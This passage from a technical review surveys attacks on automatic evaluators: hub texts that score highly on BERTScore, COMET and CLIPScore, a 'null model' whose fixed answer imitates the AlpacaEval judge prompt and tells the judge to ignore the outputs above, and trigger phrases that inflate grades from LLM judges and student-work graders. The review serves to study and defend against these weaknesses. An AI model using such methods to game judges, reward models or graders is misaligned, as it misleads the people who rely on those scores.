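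How the full stop looks after rescaling is a matter of arithmetic. An example in the software's documentation, PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, has a raw F1 of 0.959 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759, which puts the baseline $b$ at about 0.831. If Mu and Lim's scores came from the same model, they convert as follows:

| Output | Raw BERTScore | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.892 | 0.36 |
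| SimCLS, the best summariser | 0.889 | 0.34 |
| Pointer-generator, the weakest summariser | 0.864 | 0.20 |
| Average random sentence pair | 0.831 | 0 |

The full stop's score no longer looks excellent, but no other score does either, and the full stop still ranks first. The last row also shows that a full stop scores well above a random sentence, so the floor is only part of the explanation, and something about the full stop in particular must help.

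The formulas for precision and recall suggest what that is. Precision is an average over the tokens of the hypothesis, and here there is only one, whose best partner is probably a full stop in the reference. Suppose that match has a similarity of 0.95, and that the hypothesis's full stop has an average similarity of 0.84 with all the reference's tokens. F1 is then 0.892. (Both inputs are invented, as Mu and Lim report only the total.)

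Measurements with rescaling support the same conclusion. Caglayan and colleagues used rescaling throughout, and their constant sentence for a set of English video captions had a BERTScore of 0.500, which is 83% of a trained baseline's 0.605. On BLEU, the same sentence got 40% of the baseline's score, even though the search had chosen it to do well on BLEU.

A full stop scores zero on ROUGE, so it would fail an evaluation that used both metrics. Mu and Lim therefore built an output in two parts. The first is a long constant string of symbols, which they found with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly mutates and recombines the best candidates. They tuned the string to match one reference summary, then repeatedly retuned it to whichever summary it matched worst. After about five rounds, it matched almost any sentence. The second part consists of broken phrases from the article, which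 a small model chooses by predicting which words the reference will contain.

The string of symbols fills all 512 tokens the BERTScore model can read, so the phrases after it don't affect BERTScore. ROUGE ignores the symbols and counts only the phrases. The better version of the combined output scored 48.2 on ROUGE-1, above SimCLS at 46.7. Its BERTScore of 0.878 was higher than those of three of the six summarisers. Averaged over ROUGE, BERTScore and METEOR, another word-matching metric, it ranked second behind SimCLS. Adding a second metric doesn't help much if an attacker can write a separate passage for each metric.

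### Why one point can lie close to many others

A text that scores well against almost everything is an example of hubness. In a collection of high-dimensional vectors, a few vectors, called hubs, tend to be among the nearest neighbours of many others. Radovanović and colleagues showed in 2010 that hubs occur in many kinds of data. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) recounts how hubs have since caused problems in speech recognition, recommendation and multimedia search, where they repeatedly appear as irrelevant results.

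A small example shows how this happens. Take three unrelated references with the following embeddings, each of length one:

$$A = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0,\ 0), \quad B = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6,\ 0), \quad C = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.6)$$

Suppose three reference sentences have the embeddings $(0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)$, $(0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0, 0, 0.6)$. The first coordinate represents what all sentences in the collection have in common, and the others represent what is specific to each. The cosine between any two of these embeddings is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, but their average, $(0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$, has a cosine of 0.87 with each of the three. If a mediocre translator's sentences have a cosine of 0.78 with their own references, they score well above an unrelated sentence but below the average on all three items.

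No vector can do better in total. The sum of the cosines between a vector $\mathbf{v}$ and the references $\mathbf{v}_i$ is

$$\sum_i \frac{\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert} = \frac{\mathbf{v}^\top}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert} \sum_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

and this is largest when $\mathbf{v}$ points in the same direction as the sum of the references, which is also the direction of their average.

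The hub's advantage shrinks as the collection grows, but it doesn't disappear. With a thousand references built in the same way, each with a dimension of its own, the average has a cosine of 0.80 with every one of them, still above the translator's 0.78. This depends heavily on the size of the first coordinate, which all the references share. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the cosine with the average would fall to about 0.30, and any reasonable translation would score higher. A hub can therefore do the most damage in an embedding space with a high floor, where even unrelated texts have high cosines.

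All this concerns vectors, and an attacker has to submit text. There may be no sentence whose embedding lies anywhere near the best hub.

### Building a hub text for COMET

Deguchi and colleagues tried to find a single fixed text that COMET-22 would score highly on every test item. They developed their method for a "metric hack" competition at a Japanese workshop in March 2025, and won. They tuned on the WMT 2023 test sets (2,074 sentence pairs for English–Japanese and 557 for English–German) and tested the result on 997 new pairs from 2024 for each language.

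The first step optimizes an embedding directly instead of a text. COMET's output layer is a neural network rather than a cosine, so no formula gives the best hub. Deguchi and colleagues started from the average embedding of the references and adjusted it by gradient descent, keeping the rest of COMET fixed. They ran 10,000 updates, until the average score over the tuning pairs became hard to improve. This requires access to the metric's internals, which anyone can get by downloading COMET.

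To turn the hub vector into words, they then trained an inversion model to reconstruct sentences from their COMET embeddings. They trained the Japanese version on a million sentences. Given the hub vector, it generated 1,024 candidate sentences, and the researchers kept the one with the best average score on the tuning pairs. That sentence was readable Japanese but worked poorly as a hub.

The last step improves that sentence token by token. At each position, the search tries all 250,000 tokens in COMET's vocabulary and keeps whichever raises the average score most. It repeats this over the whole sentence until a full pass changes nothing. The table gives the scores on the 2024 data, on a scale of 0 to 100. M2M100, a small translation model from 2021, translated each sentence individually.

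| Output | COMET, English–Japanese | chrF, English–Japanese | COMET, English–German | chrF, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| Hub vector (step 1) | 91.1 | – | 97.1 | – |
| Decoded sentence (step 2) | 61.3 | 4.2 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| Refined hub text (step 3) | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |

Decoding lowered the score by 30 points in Japanese and 50 in German, and the token search recovered only part of the loss while making the text less fluent. The final English–Japanese text mixes Japanese with fragments of Czech, Burmese, Thai and Chinese, and would not pass for a translation. The readable sentence from step 2 would be harder to filter out, as Deguchi and colleagues point out, but it scored 61.3, ten points below M2M100, so the experiment did not produce a text that was both readable and competitive.

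COMET's design makes the search practical. Testing 250,000 tokens at one position against 2,074 sentence pairs requires over 500 million scores. COMET encodes each text separately, so its large encoder has to run only once per candidate, and the small output layer then computes the scores. Replacing a token took 44 seconds on eight graphics cards, and the full English–Japanese search made 140 replacements in an hour and three quarters. BLEURT joins hypothesis and reference in one input, so the same search would have to run the whole network 500 million times for each position.

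In Japanese, the hub text beat M2M100 by almost eight points on sentences not used in the search. In German, it beat a weak translator by less than two points. The hub text's scores still varied between sentences, from 42.5 to 91.7 for English–Japanese, although M2M100's varied far more.

Deguchi and colleagues also insert the hub text into the WMT 2023 English–Japanese ranking, where its score of 83.1 puts it above six actual entries. The 2023 data was the tuning set, so the search had already optimised the text for those sentences, which makes the result less impressive. Their worry about competitions is still reasonable, because in 2024 WMT used automatic scores, including COMET, to decide which systems would go on to human evaluation. Annotators would have rejected a hub text at once, but it would already have taken a real system's place.

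The English–Japanese text carried over only partly to other language pairs. It scored 63.4 on Japanese–English, 62.1 on English–German and 60.7 on German–English, below M2M100 each time and 15 points below it on German–English. An attacker could not win a competition with these scores, but they are far higher than ordinary nonsense would get. On the same year's English–German data, Zouhar and colleagues measured 0.335 for empty lines and 0.837 for a good commercial-style online system. A jumble of mostly Japanese words, submitted as German, therefore scored more than halfway from the first to the second. The weakness seems to come largely from COMET's shared multilingual space and only partly from its handling of Japanese.

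### The same search on image captions

On CLIPScore, a metric for image captions, the average really is the best hub. The CLIP model embeds pictures and texts in one space, and CLIPScore rates a caption as 2.5 times the cosine between its embedding and the picture's, without using human reference captions. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (2026), the same team (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai) averaged the image embeddings, decoded the result, and improved the token search by keeping up to 20 candidate texts at a time instead of one.

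Used as the caption for every MSCOCO photograph, the resulting string scored 0.842 on average, while captions that people had written for the individual pictures averaged 0.759. The string beat the human caption on 78.6% of the pictures. The older search, with one candidate at a time, had reached only 0.732. COMET's 79.1 also came from the older search, so a better search might well find a text that scores higher.

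Dividing the scores by 2.5 gives the cosines, which show why the attack works so well here. A human caption has an average cosine of only about 0.30 with its own picture, because CLIP places texts and images in separate regions of the space. A text therefore needs a cosine of just 0.34 with every picture to outscore the human captions. Deguchi and colleagues traced the search and saw the hub text move away from the other texts and towards the middle of the images.

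When the experiment was repeated on ten CLIP-type models, the hub text's average score on MSCOCO was higher than the human captions' for all ten. The most vulnerable model, which scored the hub text higher on 90% of pictures, was also one of those whose scores agree best with human ratings. On a second set of photographs, which show less familiar objects and which the search had not used for tuning, the hub text had the higher average for five of the ten models. Several of the strings contain "photo" or "photographer", words that must be common in web captions, so the training data probably helps determine where the hubs are.

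### Null models on leaderboards with LLM judges

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known fixed-text attack on LLM judges in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. Their "null model" is a few lines of code that return the same string whatever the user asks. They ran it on three benchmarks that developers use to advertise new chatbots, each with GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's on 805 instructions and reports a win rate corrected for length, since judges tend to favour long answers. Arena-Hard-Auto makes similar comparisons on 500 prompts. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and the judge scores each answer on its own from 1 to 10.

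The first attempts were 16 persuasive constant answers, written with ChatGPT's help, that praised their own accuracy and structure or appealed to the scoring rubric. GPT-4 chose these over the real answers less than 1% of the time. A simple command to ignore the directions and output the letter "M", the null model's label, had a win rate of 0.0%.

The null model's answer worked by imitating AlpacaEval's own prompt. The benchmark's template presents the instruction, then the two answers labeled "m" and "M", then the request for a verdict. The null model's answer imitates the end of an answer field, followed by a direction to ignore the outputs above and a new instruction to output nothing. Two empty answers follow, with "M" listed first. If the judge treats this as the real comparison, the two answers are identical and both follow the instruction. GPT-4 tends to pick the first of two equal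 options, so it picks "M". The benchmark also runs comparisons in the opposite order, with the null model as "m". Zheng and colleagues arranged the text so that, in this order, it displaces the rival's answer and the verdict becomes "m".

A stronger version added a prefix of meaningless tokens. A random search changed the prefix a little at a time and kept the changes that made GPT-4 more likely to choose the null model. The search used only ten instructions from a public dataset, so the attacker did not need to see the benchmark's questions.

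| Output | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation prompt | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Imitation prompt with searched prefix | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0 | 9.55 |
| Best verified real model, October 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6 | 8.96 |

Correcting a benchmark for one known bias can reward an unrelated attack. The length correction, meant to stop models from winning by being wordy, raised the imitation prompt's win rate by 17 points because the text is short.

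Zheng and colleagues also tested two defenses. Keeping the exact template secret did not help when the judge was Llama-3-8B. They ran the prefix search on four reworded versions of the template, and the resulting text still won 92.1% of comparisons under the official one. A filter for improbable text also failed. When its threshold was high enough to let through all of GPT-4's answers, it also let through the imitation prompt, because the prompt is mostly ordinary English and formatting.

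### Embedding geometry and prompt structure

A hub text scores well on COMET because of where its embedding lies. It contains no instruction, and rewriting all the software around the model would not change its score. The imitation prompt scores well with GPT-4 because the judge relies on punctuation and headings to tell which parts of its input are instructions. COMET takes no instructions, so this kind of attack has no earlier equivalent among learned metrics.

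The persuasive answers' failure shows that they rarely beat good answers, not that a judge gives worthless text no credit. Their win rate therefore can't be compared with the score of 0.35 that COMET gives worthless text. Measured by win rate, COMET is just as strict, since an empty line beat a real translation in only 0.16% of Zouhar and colleagues' cases. With both kinds of evaluator, ordinary worthless text loses almost every direct comparison, and an attacker has to construct something unusual to win.

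The attacks on COMET and on LLM judges are also more alike in how they were built than in how they have been explained. With Llama-3 as the judge, the imitation prompt alone had a win rate of only 2.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4% for the 70-billion one. Adding the prefix found by search raised both above 95%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Llama-3 is harder to mislead with a fake prompt because it follows instructions less well than GPT-4. That could explain the gap to GPT-4, but it would also predict a lower win rate on the smaller Llama model, where the rate was slightly higher. It also doesn't explain why meaningless tokens had such a large effect. Much like the last step of the COMET attack, the search that found them changes a token, measures the average result over a few examples, and keeps the changes that help. Nobody has shown what the prefix does inside the judge,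 so its success on Llama-3 may be due as much to a weakness in the model's learned representations as to confusion about the prompt.

High agreement with human annotators did not protect judges from a fixed-text attack either. Llama-3-70B matched the majority of human annotators in 68.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons, almost the same as GPT-4's 69.2% and higher than the 65.7% for individual annotators.

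A fixed text can also succeed without a token search or a fake prompt, as Zhao and colleagues showed with short openers. Their judges only checked whether an answer matched a reference. In AlpacaEval, by contrast, GPT-4 always compared the fixed text with another model's full answer, which makes an empty answer much harder to miss.

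## Short phrases that raise the score of any text

A universal trigger is a short phrase that raises an ordinary answer's score when attached to it, whatever the rest of the answer says. A hub text, by contrast, replaces the whole answer, so any reader can see that something is wrong. Once someone has found a trigger, a student or competition entrant can add it to any submission without technical skill or access to the evaluator. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, where short phrases made text classifiers, reading-comprehension systems and a text generator produce outputs that the attacker had chosen. The universal suffix that Yan and colleagues found for BARTScore is similar but weaker, since it left the score of a good translation unchanged instead of raising it.

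### How the search works

Let $F(x)$ be the score an evaluator gives to a text $x$, and write $x \oplus \delta$ for the text with the phrase $\delta$ added at the end. The attacker has a sample of $M$ texts and a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, and wants the phrase of $L$ words with the highest average score:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{V}^L}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} F(x_m \oplus \delta)$$

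Averaging over many texts makes the phrase universal, because a phrase that raises one text's score but lowers the others' gets a low average. Trying every phrase is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^{16}$ four-word phrases.

Greedy search builds the phrase one word at a time. At each step, it tries every word in the vocabulary and keeps the one that gives the highest average score. Finding a four-word phrase this way takes 40,000 trials. The search needs only the evaluator's scores, not access to its internals. Because it never revises earlier words, it can miss phrases whose words raise the score only in combination.

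### Graders of student work

Researchers first used triggers to raise the marks that automatic graders gave to student work. Like learned metrics, these graders are neural models trained on human marks.

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Spoken Language Assessment Systems*, Raina, Gales and Knill (2020) attacked a grader for a spoken test of business English. A speech recogniser transcribes the candidate's answer, BERT turns the transcript into vectors, and a neural network predicts a mark from 0 to 6. The researchers used their own simpler grader to pick 100 promising words, then built a phrase from them with a greedy search on the answers of 200 speakers. On 202 other speakers, a six-word phrase raised the average mark from 3.49 to 4.33. Twenty words raised it to about 5.7, although that is a lot to add to answers averaging 79 words. Random words did not help. The researchers added the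 phrase directly to the transcripts. If candidates had spoken it, the recogniser might have garbled it, since it got about one word in five wrong.

The attack only reduced correlation with human marks, a standard test of a grader, from 0.749 to 0.700, presumably because most candidates' marks rose by similar amounts. But the share of marks within half a grade of the human one fell from 60% to 27%.

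Whether a phrase worked on another grader depended on what that grader took as input. The same six words raised the average mark by only 0.14 on a statistical grader that used hand-designed features of the transcript. A phrase found by attacking that grader directly raised its average by 0.39 and that of a neural network with the same features by 0.53, but changed the BERT-based grader's average by only 0.05.

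Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (2020), in *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*, attacked a BERT model that compares a student's answer to a science question with a reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or contradictory. They started from a filler phrase and used the model's gradients to find better words. They searched on wrong answers about electricity, then put the two-word triggers they found in front of wrong answers from a different collection covering several sciences. On questions the grader had not seen in training, the share of incorrect answers it marked as correct rose from 27.4% to 37.5%. Triggers found on this model worked even better on a second one trained the same way, raising the share from 27.2% to 50%.

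Filighera and colleagues point out that at that rate, a student could pass an exam with a 50% threshold without answering any question correctly. This is a best case, because they chose the triggers that worked best on the test answers. Many of the wrong answers graded as correct also showed some familiarity with the topic. When the grader's training data included other answers to the same questions, the rate reached 32.5%.

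Filighera, Ochs and colleagues (2022) later inserted adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers instead of adding a fixed phrase. The insertions lowered the accuracy of BERT and T5 graders by 10 to 22 percentage points and did not make human graders significantly more suspicious of cheating.

### Four words and an LLM judge

Raina, Lu and Gales (2022) applied universal attacks to grammar-correction tools in *Grammatical Error Correction Systems for Automated Assessment*. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) then applied them to LLM judges in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, which they describe as the first study of its kind. They used two datasets of human-rated texts. SummEval contains 100 news articles, each with summaries from 16 systems, and TopicalChat contains 60 conversations, each with six possible replies.

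The judge was FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters. For pointwise scoring, it rated a text from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each. For pairwise comparison, they showed it the two texts in both orders and averaged the probability that it preferred a given one. They learned each phrase from just 40 summaries or 24 replies and tested it on the remaining 80% of articles and conversations. The pointwise phrases are mostly rare words of praise.

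Raina, Liusie and Gales compared the two protocols on one scale by ranking each attacked text against its unattacked alternatives, with 1 as the best rank. A phrase with no effect leaves the average rank at 8.5 out of 16 for summaries and 3.5 out of 6 for replies. The table shows the results for four-word phrases.

| | Pointwise score | Pointwise rank | Pairwise win probability | Pairwise rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
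| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 → 4.74 | 1.03 | 50% → 51.3% | 7.96 |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 1.71 | 50% → 57.1% | 6.32 |
| Replies, overall quality | 2.93 → 4.63 | 1.07 | 50% → 53.9% | 3.16 |

Adding four words was enough to put almost any text in first place under pointwise scoring, but under pairwise comparison they moved a summary up by between about half a place and two places in a ranking of 16.

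The researchers also attacked the rating for continuity, which is how well a reply follows on from the conversation. They report that the pointwise score rose from 3.02 to 4.32 on FlanT5-xl, but the same figures appear in an appendix table for GPT-3.5. The figures almost certainly belong to GPT-3.5, because every average in that table is a whole number of points divided by the 48 test conversations, and GPT-3.5 was the only judge whose scores were not weighted averages.

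The gap is partly due to how poorly FlanT5-xl rated summaries one at a time. Its average scores for the 16 summarisers ranged only from 3.61 to 3.79, so one extra point was enough to lift any of them above the rest. Its pointwise scores for overall quality had a correlation of 0.25 with human ratings, compared with 0.55 for its pairwise judgements, and judgements that depend more on the summary itself should be less affected by an added phrase. This cannot be the whole explanation, because on replies the two protocols correlated about equally well with human ratings (0.36 and 0.39) and the gap was just as striking.

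The same attack mostly failed on UniEval, a learned metric fine-tuned to rate summaries. The four-word phrase lowered its overall score from 0.80 to 0.73, and even the first word the search chose lowered it. Only the fluency score rose, from 0.74 to 0.77. A fine-tuned metric therefore resisted an attack that worked on a general-purpose LLM, although fine-tuning had not protected the graders of student work. UniEval may penalise stray words at the end of a summary, but Raina and colleagues did not investigate why the attack failed.

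### Uneven transfer

An attacker often can't run thousands of trials on the judge that will do the scoring. Raina, Liusie and Gales therefore took the phrases they had learned on FlanT5-xl and tried them on three other judges, using pointwise scoring. These are the average ranks with four words added:

| Judge | Summaries, overall quality (of 16) | Replies, overall quality (of 6) | Replies, continuity (of 6) |
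|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.30 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.46 | 2.98 | 1.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.48 | 3.79 | 1.86 |

The continuity phrase raised scores from all three models. The phrase for overall summary quality raised scores from Llama 2 but slightly lowered them from Mistral and GPT-3.5. The consistency phrase had almost no effect even on Llama 2, whose average score went from 2.37 to 2.38.

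Shorter phrases sometimes transferred better to GPT-3.5. On continuity, a single word raised its average score from 3.02 to 4.85, more than the full phrase did. On overall quality of replies, three words raised the score from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding a fourth lowered it to 2.36. Raina, Liusie and Gales suggest that longer phrases start to fit peculiarities of FlanT5-xl, which seems plausible. GPT-3.5 was most vulnerable on continuity, which was also the quality on which it agreed best with human raters (correlation 0.58).

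Their summary of these results is too strong. They write that the phrases cause Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 to return the maximum score regardless of the text. Mistral's average never rose above 3.30 out of 5, and Llama 2's highest was 4.44. Only GPT-3.5's average for continuity came close to the maximum. However, searching directly on Llama 2 worked at least as well as using the transferred phrases, so a judge that is unaffected by a transferred phrase may still be vulnerable to one found by searching on that judge.

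### Why pairwise comparison resisted

Pairwise comparison may resist the attack because the phrase has to work against any competing text, which is harder than raising a score in isolation. This is one of two explanations that Raina, Liusie and Gales offer, and they did not test it.

The other concerns the order of the texts. Suppose the judge answers "A" when it prefers the first text. With the attacked text first, the phrase has to make "A" more likely, and with the attacked text second, it has to make "A" less likely. The final result averages the two:

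$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(P(\text{A} \mid \text{attacked text first}) + 1 - P(\text{A} \mid \text{attacked text second})\Big)$$

A phrase that raises the probability of "A" to 0.9 in both orders gains nothing, because the average score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 + 1 - 0.9) = 0.5$. To succeed, the phrase must raise the probability of "A" when its text is shown as A and lower it when its text is shown as B.

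Raina, Liusie and Gales tested this explanation by always putting the attacked text in the same place, which removes the conflict. The attack improved only a little. With the attacked summary always first, the best phrase raised the summary's chance of winning from 41.5% to 50.0% and its average rank to 6.17. With both orders, the best phrase for the same quality had reached 54.5% and an average rank of 6.97. Both ranks are far from the pointwise rank of 1.03, and the researchers conclude that something else must account for much of the resistance.

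A poor search may partly explain this result. In the two-order experiment on summaries, adding a second word lowered the win probability from 52.8% to 46.5%, below its starting value. The algorithm always adds a word, even if every available word lowers that probability, and it learned from only one pair of summaries for each of 20 articles. Its failure to find an effective phrase is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

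Zheng and colleagues' null model also shows that pairwise judges are not always safe. It gave the same fixed answer to every prompt and won most comparisons on AlpacaEval, even though the competing answer changed each time. However, the fixed answer was much longer than four words and imitated the judge's prompt. Nobody has shown that adding a few ordinary words to a bad answer can have the same effect.

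### Tests on newer judges

FlanT5-xl, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are old models. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) included the greedy phrase among 15 attacks on four newer judges that rated translations. The phrase belongs to a group of attacks that search a vocabulary or need access to a model's internals. These attacks transferred poorly, and on average they lowered the pointwise score on all four judges after a correction for changes in text quality. The correction relies on BLEURT, which can itself be badly wrong. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5, but with other attacks.

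Their searches ran on fixed budgets, which may have made the judges look safer than they are. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked search-ranking models and reward models, which score replies during chatbot training. They found that a small budget could make these models seem more robust than they were, so they ran their attacks for up to 512 steps with 256 candidates at each step.

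Learned phrases can still work on a model from 2026 when the attacker can query it directly. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that answers set questions about a text with probabilities and no prose. The attack learned one suffix per dataset, using ten documents. These suffixes reversed the decision on 43% of unseen documents, while common injected instructions reversed none in 10,240 tests. Most of the decisions were classifications rather than quality ratings, so the result only suggests that LLM judges may also be vulnerable.

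It is harder to say whether the gap between pointwise and pairwise judging still exists. Li and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison gives partial protection. Their strongest attack, which uses written instructions instead of a learned phrase, succeeded in 94.6% of pointwise tests and 51.1% of pairwise ones. But they counted any corrected rise in the score as a pointwise success, while a pairwise attack succeeded only if the judge failed to choose a good reference answer over a deliberately bad one. The pointwise criterion is very easy to meet. For GPT-5, the attacks succeeded in 83% of pointwise tests but raised the score by an average of only about 1.2 points out of 10.

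The pairwise figures also depend heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt. One attack succeeded against Mistral 7B in 37.5% of comparisons under one common template and in 96.3% under another. Adding competing answers reduced attack success more consistently. In a small test with one judge, the attacked answer came first much less often when the judge chose among three answers instead of two.

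*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, by Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), reports a gap in the opposite direction. They took pairs of chatbot answers, had o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordy or flattering style, and asked Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 judges to evaluate the pair again. The preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but only 9% of the time when the judge scored each answer separately. Some flips may not have been mistakes, since o3-mini may have improved some answers, but that would not explain why the same rewrites affected pointwise scores so much less.

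A second experiment by Tripathi and colleagues suggests why. They gave the judges pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly, although the prompt allowed ties. Because a pairwise judge nearly always picks a winner, a small difference in style can decide between answers that a pointwise judge would score as equal. The phrases learned on FlanT5-xl, by contrast, clearly raised scores when the model rated texts in isolation but did little when it compared two texts. Moving from pointwise to pairwise judging could therefore reduce the damage from a learned phrase while making the judge easier to sway with confident prose.

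## Errors that metrics and judges fail to penalise

A bad text can score well even without a trigger phrase if the evaluator barely penalises its errors. A translation that gives the wrong year or drops the word "not" can harm a reader, even though it differs from a correct one by only a few characters.

Researchers have found such errors both by searching for text that a metric overrates and by damaging good texts on purpose.

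### Letting a metric choose the translation

Translation systems usually choose their output with beam search. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead samples many translations of the same source and picks the one that a metric rates closest, on average, to the others. Let $x$ be the source, $C$ the set of samples, and $u(x, h, h')$ the metric's score for $h$ when $h'$ takes the place of the reference. The chosen translation is

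$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h' \in C} u(x, h, h')$$

If the model is good, its samples should cluster around a correct translation, so a sample near the middle of the cluster is a safe choice. The "risk" in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is an expected loss, as in minimum risk training, but MBR decoding doesn't change the model or require a human reference.

When a metric is used to select from many candidates, one with an error that it hardly penalises can win. In this invented example, the source gives the year 1970 and there are three candidates, A, B and C. For differences in wording, the metric deducts 0.20 between A and B, and 0.12 between C and either of them. The table shows each candidate's average score against the other two, under two different penalties for a mismatched year.

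| Candidate | Mismatched year costs 0.02 | Mismatched year costs 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct year | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| B: correct year, different wording | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| C: wrong year, wording between A and B | 0.86 | 0.76 |

With the small penalty, C wins even though the other two candidates agree on the right year.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this effect to look for flaws in COMET. They trained standard German–English and English–German translation models, sampled 100 translations for each of about 2,000 sentences from WMT 2021, and used different metrics to choose among them. They tested a 2020 version of COMET trained on overall quality ratings and a 2021 version trained on scores based on individual errors marked by annotators. One translation chosen with COMET gave 1980 instead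 of 1970 as the year a musician left his band, and another misspelt the name of Algeria's president.

A script then compared the numbers in each chosen translation with those in the source, and the researchers checked every mismatch by hand, since "3 pm" and "15:00" can both be right. These are the shares of numbers that were really wrong, over both directions:

| Metric that chose the translation | Wrong numbers |
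|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

It is surprising that the 2021 version did so much worse, because annotators who mark individual errors ought to catch a wrong number.

The evidence on personal names is less consistent. Amrhein and Sennrich used an F1 score out of 100 to measure how well the names in each chosen translation matched those in the reference. For English–German, the 2020 version of COMET scored 54.2 and BLEU scored 62.5. For German–English, the two were nearly level, at 65.3 and 65.1, and only the 2021 version of COMET was clearly worse, at 58.2.

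Ordinary beam search got more numbers right than any of the MBR selections, so most of the errors came from the random samples. The 16.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often COMET misjudges the output of a normal system. It matters more for anyone who uses COMET to select from a large pool of samples or to train a model.

### How much a wrong number costs

Amrhein and Sennrich measured the penalties directly. They made one change to the human translation of each sentence and recorded how much its average COMET score against the 100 samples changed. They used the 2020 version of COMET, which its developers recommended at the time.

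| Change | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit replaced | −0.024 | −0.011 |
| Whole number replaced | −0.064 | −0.040 |
| Whole name replaced | −0.122 | −0.103 |
| One letter replaced in a noun | −0.270 | −0.180 |
| Whole noun replaced | −0.320 | −0.347 |
| Unrelated sentence | −1.277 | −1.560 |

Averaged over all types of edit and both directions, changing a number lowered the score by 0.037, changing a name by 0.068 and changing a noun by 0.232. A typing error in a noun, which most readers would correct without trouble, lowered the score more than four times as much as a completely different number did. BLEU and chrF++ scores, by contrast, fell more for changes to numbers and names than for changes to nouns.

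Differences in wording can outweigh penalties this small. When Amrhein and Sennrich swapped one correct human translation for another, the score rose or fell by 0.111 on average. A correct translation with slightly unusual wording can therefore score below a wrong one with typical wording, as in the invented example.

The samples were poor substitutes for references, which might have hidden COMET's real sensitivity. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore repeated the test with two human references in place of the samples, making the same changes to beam search output. The penalties rose to 0.068 for numbers and 0.360 for nouns, so the penalty for nouns was still about five times as large.

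An earlier test at WMT 2021 seemed to show that COMET did not have this fault, because the metric usually scored a correct translation above a copy with swapped numbers. The two results can both be true. When two translations differ only in a number, any penalty for the error ranks them correctly, but in a pool of varied candidates the penalty must be large enough to outweigh their other differences.

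Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that COMET's encoder learned similar vectors for different numbers and for different rare names, and that later training on ratings can't easily undo this. When they retrained COMET with synthetic errors in numbers and names, it penalised such errors more, but still not enough.

### Breeding bad translations

MBR decoding can only pick from what the translation model has produced. Jon and Bojar (2024), in *GAATME*, used a genetic algorithm to build new candidates for Czech–English. For each sentence, it starts with 40 machine translations, copied to make a population of 2,000, and repeats the following steps for 150 generations:

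1. Crossover cuts two translations at a random point and swaps the ends. "He went to see them" and "I saw my house", each cut after the first word, become "He saw my house" and "I went to see them".
2. Mutation adds, removes or replaces words at random. New words come from the reference or from a large English word list.
3. The program calculates a fitness score for each candidate.
4. The program repeatedly draws three candidates at random and keeps the fittest, until it has a new population.

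The fitness score rewards one metric and can penalise the others. If $m_t$ is the metric under attack and $K$ is a set of control metrics,

$$F(h) = m_t(h) - w \sum_{k \in K} m_k(h)$$

With $w = 0$ the search maximises one metric. With a larger $w$, it favours texts that this metric scores highly and the others score badly. Jon and Bojar tried values up to 0.1. Because the search uses the reference, it can expose flaws in a metric but wouldn't help a competitor who can't see the references.

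They checked 50 outputs by hand for each metric at the lowest and highest values of $w$. They counted an output as adversarial if it scored higher than the original machine translation and the search had introduced a serious error.

| Metric under attack | Adversarial, $w = 0$ | Adversarial, $w = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 78% | 76% |
| chrF | 78% | 96% |
| BLEU | 70% | 98% |
| COMET-22 | 26% | 38% |
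| COMET-20 | 22% | 78% |
| UniTE | 22% | 44% |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 20% | 30% |

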